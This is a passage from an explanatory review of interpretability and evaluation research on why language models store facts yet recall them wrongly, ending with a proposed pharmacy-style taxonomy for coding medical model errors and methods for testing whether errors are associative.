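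Agarwal's result is the most direct support from work on existing models for a separate selection step. It fits best with a second version of Ravfogel and colleagues' proof, in which attention selects the fact, with one head for each relation and no MLP block. The relation held at the last token would determine which fact is extracted from the subject. However, Agarwal used short fill-in-the-blank prompts and caused the errors by intervention. The result therefore shows that a wrong relation at the last token is enough to cause a wrong-relation error, but not that ordinary errors begin there. Capitals and languages are also different types of answer, whereas indications and contraindications are the same type.

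### Neurons for a relation

A study of family relations comes closer to the medical problem, because the answers to "who is the father?" and "who is the mother?" are both people. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 relations in two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each relation, the researchers found the 3,000 neurons (individual units of an MLP block) whose activity best distinguished its prompts from others. They switched these off and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects they had not used to find the neurons.

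Switching off the 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, although they were only 0.4% of the neurons in the smaller model's MLP blocks. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Switching off just 50 neurons cut the smaller model's accuracy from 80% to 50% on the question of which constellation a star is in. Because the test facts had new subjects, the neurons must play some part in handling the relation itself. This supports the idea that the model processes the relation separately from the subject, though it does not show that the neurons select an answer from a stored sum.

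The relations "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the "father" neurons also lowered accuracy on prompts about mothers. Some of the overlap may exist because many of the same people appeared in both sets of prompts. But if relations with the same type of answer generally share neurons, a model could be more likely to confuse "treats" with "should be avoided in".

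Some relations also seemed to interfere with each other. In the smaller model, accuracy on facts about mothers rose when the researchers switched off the neurons for any one of five other relations. Competition between relations could explain this, but small improvements could also be due to chance. With only 50 test facts, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by two points.

Popovič and Färber looked for the relation in the output of attention heads just before the answer. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, a simple classifier identified which of five relations a sentence expressed with up to 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 65% when it could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the prompt, as a separate selection step would require. The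 researchers did not intervene in the models, so the result does not show that the models use this information.

### Neurons for a subject

A selector also needs access to the right subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that provide this access, which they call "entity cells". They chose 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, and found the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each one across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

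The researchers then reversed a neuron's activity to see whether the model would lose facts about the matching subject. For 131 of the 200 subjects, the model lost those facts without similar damage to its knowledge of other subjects. When the researchers strongly reversed the neuron for Barack Obama, for instance, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1.0.

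In the opposite experiment, the researchers replaced the subject's name with "X" and activated the neuron for that subject. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated the neuron for a different subject. They chose the best activation strength for each subject, so the 63.3% is probably somewhat optimistic.

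These results suggest that a model accesses a subject separately from choosing a relation. Once the neuron for Obama is active, the question still has to determine whether the model names a spouse or a birthplace. But the researchers did not test this by varying the relation, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models they tried.

In the published list of neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. If drugs with similar names or uses also shared a neuron, the model could retrieve facts about the wrong drug before selection began. This would cause near-neighbour errors in a different way from crowding among the answers, though Yona and colleagues did not test drugs.

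### Facts spread over several layers

The idea that one vector holds all of a subject's facts may be too simple for larger models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve a fact. They used 2,000 prompts for each model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

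The researchers passed Merkel's hidden state through only some of the layers, and gave the other layers the states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the answer did not depend on Merkel's information in the skipped layers. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step. The resulting paths averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as a step. A second search, which allowed later layers, found another working path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

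This is evidence against the idea that a model stores a given fact in a single place. It also means that switching off one layer may not remove the fact, because another path can produce it. However, the researchers forced the model to use the second path, and they note that the model may not use it in normal operation.

The results neither confirm nor rule out a separate selection step. Ravfogel and colleagues allow that the sum of facts may form gradually over several layers, so a long path fits their theory. But for 44.5% of the facts in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen, the state at the end of the path was not enough on its own, and the model also needed information from Merkel's earlier states. A selector that reads one finished vector could not explain those cases.

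Word order is another complication, because most of the prompts named the relation before the subject. The model had already read "mother tongue" when it reached "Angela Merkel", so it could have started selecting the relevant fact at the subject's token. Hochman and colleagues saw no clear effect of word order on the paths, but they had only a few prompts that named the subject first.

### Directions for clinical topics

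Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used hospital discharge notes that professional coders had assigned to 17 broad disease groups, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each group, they found a direction in the model's hidden states that distinguished that group's notes from the others.

The researchers then gave 11 open models a note and a list of groups, asked them to choose the right group, and added that group's direction to the hidden state of the last token. This raised the probability of the correct choice by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models, the increase was only 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the confidence interval included zero for two of them.

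In the Qwen models, the group was almost equally easy to read at most depths, but adding its direction worked best in the second half of the network. Agarwal's results similarly showed that information can be present in a model without controlling its answer. A detector that finds "myasthenia gravis" in a hidden state therefore would not show that the model is about to name it.

These directions do not help show whether selection is a separate step, because they represent topics rather than relations. A sentence that recommends a drug for myasthenia gravis and one that warns against using it are both about a disease of the nervous system. Adding the direction for nervous system diseases could make the disease more prominent in the model's answer without making it clearer whether the drug helps or harms.

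### Testing the prediction on existing models

None of these studies counted how often an existing model's wrong answers were true of the subject under another relation. Yu and colleagues came close when they attributed many errors to late attention failing to pick the correct answer from what the model had retrieved. But that failure can also produce an answer that is merely common or similar.

Some suitable model answers may already exist. Cheang and colleagues, who defined associated hallucinations, asked models for the names of people's fathers, mothers and spouses. A researcher could count how often a model gave the father's name when asked for the mother's. If the theory is right, this would happen more often than giving the name of someone else's father, who has no connection to the subject.

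Agarwal's method could test the selection step for drugs. A researcher could start with drugs for which a model correctly names both an indication and a contraindication, then copy the last token's hidden state from "ciprofloxacin treats" into "ciprofloxacin should be avoided in people with". Copying the state from a prompt about a different drug would show whether it carried the relation or a complete answer. If the model then named a condition that ciprofloxacin treats, it must represent the two relations differently. If the copy had no effect at any layer before the state carried a complete answer, the model might represent the two relations in nearly the same way, which would help explain swaps between them.

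## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Copying hidden states between prompts requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only models' answers in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They wanted to know how often a model gets a fact wrong despite having stored it, which they call a recall failure.

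### Testing storage and recall separately

Models have usually been trained on Wikipedia, so the researchers test whether a model can reproduce a fact in its original context. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model receives the article text before Paterson's name and must complete the sentence or, in another version, answer a question about who the bassist was.

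To test recall, the researchers remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist's name, each with different wording. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers too vague to mark don't count toward the grade, so three correct answers, one incorrect and four vague would give a grade of 0.75. A fact counts as stored if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers ask the recall questions both with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate text before it answers, and without it. They leave reasoning off in the storage tasks because it might let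 a model work out a fact it had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, their set of 2,150 facts, and used the results to place each fact in one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Stored, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
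| Recall with thinking | Stored, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Stored, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither stored nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Not stored, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. However, stored facts that the model could not recall without reasoning made up 25.8% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%, but its results section gives 26% to 34%, which matches the detailed figures.

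In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and less than 20% of the facts that were not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact, rather than work it out from others.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65% (61.6 / 95.3). Someone who asks a single question will therefore see fewer recall failures than the headline figure suggests. The storage test may also overcount stored facts, because the text before the missing name averages 116 words and could help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers.

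The paper also states that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma 3 family, however, the share of stored facts that the models recalled directly rose with size, from 6% with 1 billion parameters to 24% with 4 billion, 37% with 12 billion and 47% with 27 billion. Recall failures also became more common with size, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and larger models store more of them.

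Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. An error about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never learned the fact.

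### Reversed questions

A model that learns "A is B" may fail to name A when someone asks about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed.

The models no longer did worse on reversed questions when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer.

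An older experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, some giving the name first and others the description. The table shows how well LLaMA 3 8B could then name a celebrity from the description. The open-question score measures word overlap with the right answer. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

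| Order in the training sentence | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7 | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1 | 31.4% |

When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the fact they were using, the models usually started from a name in the list of options. A model could answer the question about Paterson's band the same way, by starting from "Love and Money" in the options and recalling Paterson in the forward direction. It could then recognise the band without a link from Paterson to the band. The bottom row also shows that a model can fail a multiple-choice question about a fact it can state when asked directly.

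Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internal states of small models that had learned to answer reversed questions. Gemma 3 4B answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly when its training included filling in missing words. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never required it to fill in the name that the reversed question asked for. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as though the model had stored two separate entries. Some distance is unsurprising, because the model was about to give a different answer in each case. But if the entries are separate, some failures on reversed questions happen because the model never stored the reversed fact, even though it stored the forward one.

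A model that cannot recall a fact may also fail to recognize it. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that could not recall a fact passed the matching recognition question 37.8% of the time. If those questions had four options, guessing would produce 25%.

### What this predicts for drugs

No known study has compared "What does this drug treat?" with "Which drug treats this?" in this way. The prompts in the closed-book test by Rayeed and colleagues all start with the drug and ask for a disease. What follows is therefore a prediction.

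Drug labels name the drug first. If a model learned about pyridostigmine mainly from such text, it should answer "What does pyridostigmine treat?" more reliably than "Which drug treats myasthenia gravis?" Giving the model a list of drugs to choose from should remove most of the difference, and letting it reason should reduce it. For facts that appear mainly in articles about a disease, the open question that starts with the disease should be easier. Famous drugs appear in both kinds of text, so the difference should be smallest for them.

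A fair test would be difficult to build because reversing a question can change which answers are correct. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a fact does not always produce a valid inverse. Ciprofloxacin treats urinary tract infections, but so do many other drugs, so a model asked to name a drug that treats these infections could correctly give a different one.

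Calderon and colleagues had the same problem with films. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" could have several answers, so they added the director's name. For a question about drugs, researchers could add the drug's class or approval year. They could instead accept any drug that treats the disease, but that would make the reversed question easier and might hide the effect.

### Supplying the first token

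If a model has stored an answer but cannot produce it, a small hint might be enough. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in a paper that shares its main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, with Ruscio and Thompson's. They started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue.

The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, released in 2024 and 2025, on three sets of general-knowledge questions in English. The main results exclude single-token answers because the hint would give away the whole answer. The table shows four of the models, including those with the lowest and highest shares of corrected errors.

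| Model | Errors without the hint | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The hint helped only when it was the correct token. A random token lowered every model's accuracy, and a plausible wrong token also lowered accuracy in the two Llama models that the researchers checked. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% without a hint, 86.1% with the correct token and 51.7% with the wrong token to which it assigned the highest probability.

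The correct token is also a hint, though. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the answer.

### Crossing the cues

Sok and colleagues designed a control to separate what the model knows from what the hint gives away:

1. Select questions for which the correct first token is not among the model's own likely candidates.
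2. Pair questions that have the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
3. Give each question its own correct first token, and separately give it the token that belongs to its partner.
4. Keep the cases in which the model originally considered the two tokens about equally likely.
5. Compare how confidently the model continues from each token.

When asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, the model might have to continue from "P" (for Paris, the correct answer) and then from "L" (for London). If the hint worked only by narrowing down the options, the model should be equally confident after either letter.

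Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions after the correct token and on 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is weak evidence of knowledge. But the four models in this test continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This preference is real but not strong. Suppose a model always favoured the correct token when it had some knowledge of the answer and otherwise chose at random. If *k* is the share of questions where it had this knowledge, it would favour the correct token in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of cases. A result of 60% implies that *k* is 20%, and 67% implies about 33%. On this rough estimate, the models had relevant knowledge for between a fifth and a third of these questions. These were among the harder questions because the correct start was not a likely candidate.

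The control has a further weakness for associative errors. The wrong token comes from an unrelated question, so greater confidence in the correct token could reflect a link to the subject rather than knowledge of the right relation. With ciprofloxacin, for example, a model might continue confidently from the start of either "myasthenia gravis" or "urinary tract infection", whichever relation the question asked about. A stricter control would compare these two.

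In an experiment closer to that comparison, researchers made Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 letters and digits. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued more confidently from the correct character than from the typical alternative on 82.7% of questions, but more confidently than from its own wrong choice on only 39.9%. Confidence could therefore distinguish the right answer from arbitrary ones, but usually not from the model's own error.

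The model's own reasoning is better evidence of stored knowledge because it involves no hint. Of the errors that the first token corrected, Llama 3.1 8B also corrected 77% in at least one of 16 reasoning attempts, and the 70-billion-parameter version corrected 62%. Among all errors, the shares were 59% and 47%, respectively.

### Why reasoning helps

Reasoning helps with a calculation by working through intermediate steps, but naming a band requires none. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning affects this kind of recall, using models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Its detailed experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions.

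Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less. On the first set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler.

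Over many attempts, filler text never matched real reasoning, so the content must matter as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. Given filler text of the same length, it named the seventh king, which is a near-neighbour error.

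False facts in the model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer in this way. When all the facts in its reasoning were correct, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time on one set of questions and 71.1% on the other. When at least one fact was false, these rates fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Some of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when attempts with and without false facts were compared on the same question.

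Even true facts might make a model's answer worse if they are about the wrong relation. A model that reasons about who should avoid ciprofloxacin could start by listing the infections the drug treats, which might make "urinary tract infection" a more likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this.

Training also affects recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, but can learn to. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model when it occasionally answered correctly made those correct answers reliable without adding new facts. This can work only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes.

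Other training may make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on a specialist subject cut accuracy on open trivia questions from 65.0% to 44.0%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests, one of them medical, held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from the trivia questions, so these scores alone do not show that the model could still recognise the trivia it no longer produced.

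### Comparison with a pharmacist's slip

A recall failure resembles a slip because the knowledge is present but the action fails. A pharmacist who picks up propranolol instead of prednisolone knows they are different drugs, and a model that names the wrong bassist may complete the sentence correctly when it is given the article. Teaching either the fact again would address the wrong problem. Aronson's category of lapses, or failures of memory, may match even more closely.

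The comparison doesn't extend to intention. The pharmacist meant to pick up prednisolone, and an interviewer can ask about that. These experiments don't show that the model intended to give the right answer before it wrote the wrong one, even though Ruscio and Thompson could sometimes read the correct answer from a model's middle layers.

A slip also has a recognisable wrong object, such as the box beside the right one. Calderon et al. and Sok et al. classed answers only as right, wrong or too vague to mark, and did not sort the wrong ones by their connection to the question. Their results therefore cannot show how many recall failures are wrong-relation errors, near-neighbour errors or errors with no connection to the subject.

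Both teams collected the answers needed to find out. Randomly chosen subjects could again show how many matches to expect by chance. With drugs, the most informative case would be a model that completes the ciprofloxacin warning with "myasthenia gravis" when given the label, but answers "urinary tract infection" when asked who should avoid the drug.

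## An error taxonomy for models, built from pharmacy categories

When a model has stored a fact but still answers wrongly, a useful error record would include both the wrong answer and the evidence that the model had stored the right one. Most published schemes for classifying model errors include the answer but not the evidence.

### What existing schemes record

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, sort medical hallucinations into seven classes:

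1. False or outdated medical facts
2. Wrong or invented citations
3. Faulty chains of reasoning
4. Neglect, distortion or invention of context
5. Harmful recommendations
6. Failure to follow instructions
7. Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex

One answer can fit several classes. If a patient's notes mention myasthenia gravis and a model recommends ciprofloxacin, the answer both neglects the context and makes a harmful recommendation. The class for false facts is broad, covering facts about a different drug, facts about the right drug under the wrong relation, and invented facts.

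The detector, a group of OpenAI models, assessed only the text of each response, so it could identify "faulty chains of reasoning" but could not show that they led to the conclusions. The hallucination rates, which averaged 62.6% for closed models and 72.5% for open ones, are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers chose prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always hallucinated.

Harm is better recorded separately from the type of error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in answers about scholarly papers, dropped its codes for "misleading" content because many types of error can mislead a reader.

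Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, do keep harm separate. They asked cancer specialists to check 50 plain-language documents that Llama-3.3-70B had written for patients. Each error received three labels:

- Type: factual, omission, noise (unnecessary content) or language
- Scope: internal, if it concerned the patient's own report, or external, if it concerned general medical knowledge
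- Severity: minor, major or critical

The scheme has no label for the cause of an error, although the study found an important one, copying from an example in the prompt. For half the documents, the prompt included an example by an expert. At least one critical error appeared in 10 of these 25 documents, compared with 5 of the 25 written without an example. The difference was not statistically significant, but the specialists' annotations showed content carried over from the example in six documents. In some cases the model recommended the example's drug to a patient who had no indication for it. Under the scheme, this is a critical factual error, the same label given to an error caused by a lack of information about the drug, even though the remedy for copying is to change the example.

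*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduced RxBench, which tests whether models can find 14 types of error in prescriptions. Eight concern the choice of drug: wrong indication, off-label use, contraindication, known allergy, unsuitable patient group, duplication, interaction, and a better alternative available. Four concern how to give it: dose, form or route, timing, and the fluid used to dilute it. The other two are a missing allergy test and faulty paperwork.

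These types describe the doctor's errors rather than the model's, and they leave out the cause. Prescribing aspirin to a patient with an active stomach ulcer is "contraindicated drug use" whether the doctor overlooked the ulcer, did not know the risk or clicked on the wrong name.

Even pharmacists found the types hard to apply. Three groups of pharmacists scored between 0.24 and 0.32 on a scale where 1.0 means perfect agreement with the textbook's labels, and the best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.49. Some of the shortfall may come from errors they missed entirely rather than from disagreement about labels.

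The categories in an older scheme match the parts of a fact more closely. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes entity errors, which an editor can fix by changing one name, from relation errors, which need a different verb or other linking word. "Ciprofloxacin treats myasthenia gravis" could be either, because an editor could change the disease to urinary tract infection or change "treats" to "should be avoided in". Relation errors made up only 4.7% of the errors in ChatGPT's text, but this figure can't be taken as the rate of wrong-relation errors, because coders could have counted some of those as entity errors.

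### Three separate axes

The taxonomy below is new and untested. It combines these schemes with the pharmacy classifications, and it separately records what went wrong in the answer, what evidence exists about the cause, and how much harm the answer could do.

| Axis and class | How a coder recognises it | Pharmacy counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: subject | It is right for a similar drug | Wrong drug |
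| Answer: relation | It is true of this drug but answers a different question | None |
| Answer: object | It resembles the right answer | Wrong dose or formulation; none if the answer is a disease |
| Answer: invention | Nothing links it to the drug or to the right answer | None |
| Answer: omission | It leaves out a necessary fact or ignores one in the question | Omitted medicine or missed allergy |
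| Evidence: none | Only the wrong answer is available | A report that contains nothing about causes |
| Evidence: behavioural | The model's other answers support one cause over another | Laboratory tests of name confusion |
| Evidence: internal | A change inside the model alters the answer | None |
| Possible harm | A clinician judges what would happen if someone followed the answer | Ratings of potential severity |

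Relation errors have no counterpart in pharmacy categories because pharmacies classify errors by the treatment a patient received. Giving ciprofloxacin to someone with myasthenia gravis is a contraindication error, whether or not anyone believed that the drug treats the disease. The table omits interviews, which pharmacies usually rely on for evidence about cause, because they have no reliable equivalent for models.

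The medication errors that have counterparts in models are common. *Medication errors reported to the Norwegian Incident Reporting System* lists 1,354 errors of dose, strength or frequency from 2016 and 2017 (37.5%), 836 omissions (23.1%) and 548 wrong drugs (15.2%). A wrong dose from a model would usually be an object error, since the drug and the question are right but the number is wrong. Tests with questions only about diseases therefore miss the kind of error that Norwegian staff reported most.

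Coders would need three rules. The first is to code each error in an answer separately. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluTruthQA-4K* for 4,000 Arabic answers from a 9-billion-parameter model. If the main answer was right but the supporting quotation was wrong, they marked only the quotation. They found 2,419 errors in 1,789 answers, so counting one error per answer would have missed about a quarter of them.

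Coders should also agree on a list of similar drugs before they read any answers. Almost every treatable disease is an indication for some drug, so without a fixed list, coders could call nearly any wrong indication a subject error. When two classes fit an error, coders should record both, as the Norwegian system allows.

The evidence axis shows how much support a suspected cause has. A coder can write down the cause itself separately. Behavioural evidence might come from testing whether the model can complete the same fact in its original context. Internal evidence might come from blocking information about the drug inside the model.

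The NCC MERP index is unsuitable for rating harm in a test because it records what happened to a patient, and a test answer reaches no patient. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, instead asked a clinician what would probably happen if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. The clinician rated the harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death, using a scale adapted from the World Health Organization.

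### Six coded errors

Five of the six errors below are real. *DrugRAG* (2025) reports that several models repeatedly confused Tavist with Tavist ND, two antihistamine products with different ingredients. Normand and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from August 2025, misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.4 choosing enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient whose notes listed a heparin allergy. The errors about sotorasib and echinocandins come from the studies by Farquhar and Schwartz and their colleagues. The harm ratings are judgements that a clinician could dispute.

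| Error | Answer | Evidence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavist (clemastine) is the same as Tavist ND (loratadine) | Subject | None | Mild |
| Ciprofloxacin treats myasthenia gravis (invented example) | Relation | None | Severe |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D | Object | Behavioural | Severe |
| Monomil XL is an opioid | Invention | Behavioural | Moderate |
| Enoxaparin suits a patient with a heparin allergy | Omission | None | Severe |
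| Echinocandins treat histoplasmosis | Object or subject | None | Death |

None of these errors has internal evidence, which would require an experiment on the model that made it. The sotorasib error has behavioural evidence because the model named the right variant, G12C, on other attempts. The model had apparently learned something about the right answer but did not produce it reliably.

For two other patients, the model treated Monomil XL as containing clopidogrel or as a calcium channel blocker. Three different answers for one brand suggest that it didn't know the drug and was guessing. Like Monomil XL, clopidogrel and calcium channel blockers are heart drugs, so a coder might class those two answers as subject errors and the opioid answer as an invention. The same gap in knowledge can therefore produce errors in different classes.

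Two coders could reasonably classify the echinocandin error differently. One might call it an object error, because histoplasmosis resembles candidiasis, a fungal infection that these drugs do treat. The other might call it a subject error, because another antifungal, itraconazole, treats histoplasmosis. A rule that gives one class priority would make the coders agree, but it would not show which link caused GPT-3.5's error. The model also invented a case series to support its answer, which both coders should classify separately as an invention.

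### How often coders agree

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends heavily on how common a class is. Suppose two coders read 100 wrong answers and decide whether each is a relation error. The table gives two sets of invented results.

| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 30 | 2 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 10 |
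| Both say no | 50 | 78 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.05 |

In the first set, each coder says yes to 40 answers. If they chose independently, they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which makes 52% in total. Kappa is then:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

In the second set, each coder says yes to only 12 answers. Because both usually say no, they would agree about 79% of the time by chance, and kappa falls almost to zero even though the observed agreement is still 80%.

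Pakull and colleagues used another measure, Gwet's AC1, because most of the text their specialists checked contained no errors. Its estimate of chance agreement is lower when a class is rare. For two labels, the estimate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of yes answers. In the second set, that is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.75.

The two measures give opposite impressions of the same 100 judgements. The coders agreed on only two of the 22 answers that at least one of them called a relation error. The specialists in the cancer study had an AC1 of 0.72 for errors overall and 0.94 for critical errors. Pakull and colleagues take the higher figure as support for their count of critical errors, but it could mainly reflect agreement about text that contained no critical errors.

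Classifying an error is usually harder than noticing it. In Mishra and colleagues' study, annotators reached 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error but 60.3% on its exact type. A specialised taxonomy may help, since Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia (2012), in *Comparing the usability and reliability*, found that people classified medication errors more reliably with the NCC MERP taxonomy than with a general one for patient safety.

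Poor agreement also makes counts hard to interpret. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes by models, and another model placed 791 of them under "contraindications". According to the paper, one mistake could fit several categories, so a different judge might have produced a very different count.

### Testing whether errors are associative

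Even if coders agree perfectly, some of the relation errors they count will be due to chance, so a researcher needs to estimate how many.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 open questions about who should avoid a drug, and 400 of its answers name the wrong disease. In 60 of those 400 (15%), the model names a disease that the drug treats. These numbers are invented.

The simplest baseline is a disease drawn at random. If each drug treats three of the 500 diseases on a list, a random disease would match 3 / 500 = 0.6% of the time, or about 2 times in 400. The observed rate is 25 times as high. But this comparison overstates the support for the theory, because models name some diseases more often than others. High blood pressure, for example, is a likely guess for any drug, and many drugs treat it.

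A better baseline is to shuffle the model's own wrong answers between drugs and count the matches again. This keeps the type of answer and the popularity of each disease the same but breaks the link to the drug. The table shows one shuffle for four drugs, where each drug gets the answer from the row above and the first drug gets the answer from the last row.

| Drug | Model's wrong answer | Does the drug treat it? | Answer after shuffling | Does the drug treat it? |
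|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | Urinary tract infection | Yes | Hay fever | No |
| Metformin | Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Urinary tract infection | No |
| Enalapril | High blood pressure | Yes | Type 2 diabetes | No |
| Losartan | Hay fever | No | High blood pressure | Yes |

The matches fall from three to one. The remaining match occurs because enalapril and losartan treat the same condition.

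The researcher would shuffle all 400 answers thousands of times. If the shuffles averaged 20 matches (5%), the model would have made 40 more relation errors than expected by chance, or 10% of its wrong answers. If no shuffle came close to the model's 60 matches, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

A stricter test would shuffle only between drugs of the same class. If this gave 48 matches (12%), class alone could account for most of the excess, and only 12 errors would point to something specific to the drug. This would resemble the result with the fake drug names whose endings led models to facts about a whole class.

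The same method works for subject and object errors, but each needs its own baseline, because a longer list of similar drugs produces more matches by chance. In multiple-choice tests, the baseline must be calculated from the answer options, since a model that guesses can only pick one of them.

A result above the baseline would show that wrong answers follow the drug's other facts, but not why.

### When the stated cause is doubtful

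Most errors will be marked "none" on the evidence axis, so a critic could fairly ask what the taxonomy adds to a plain description. Its main use is to stop people from treating a guess about an error's cause as a finding.

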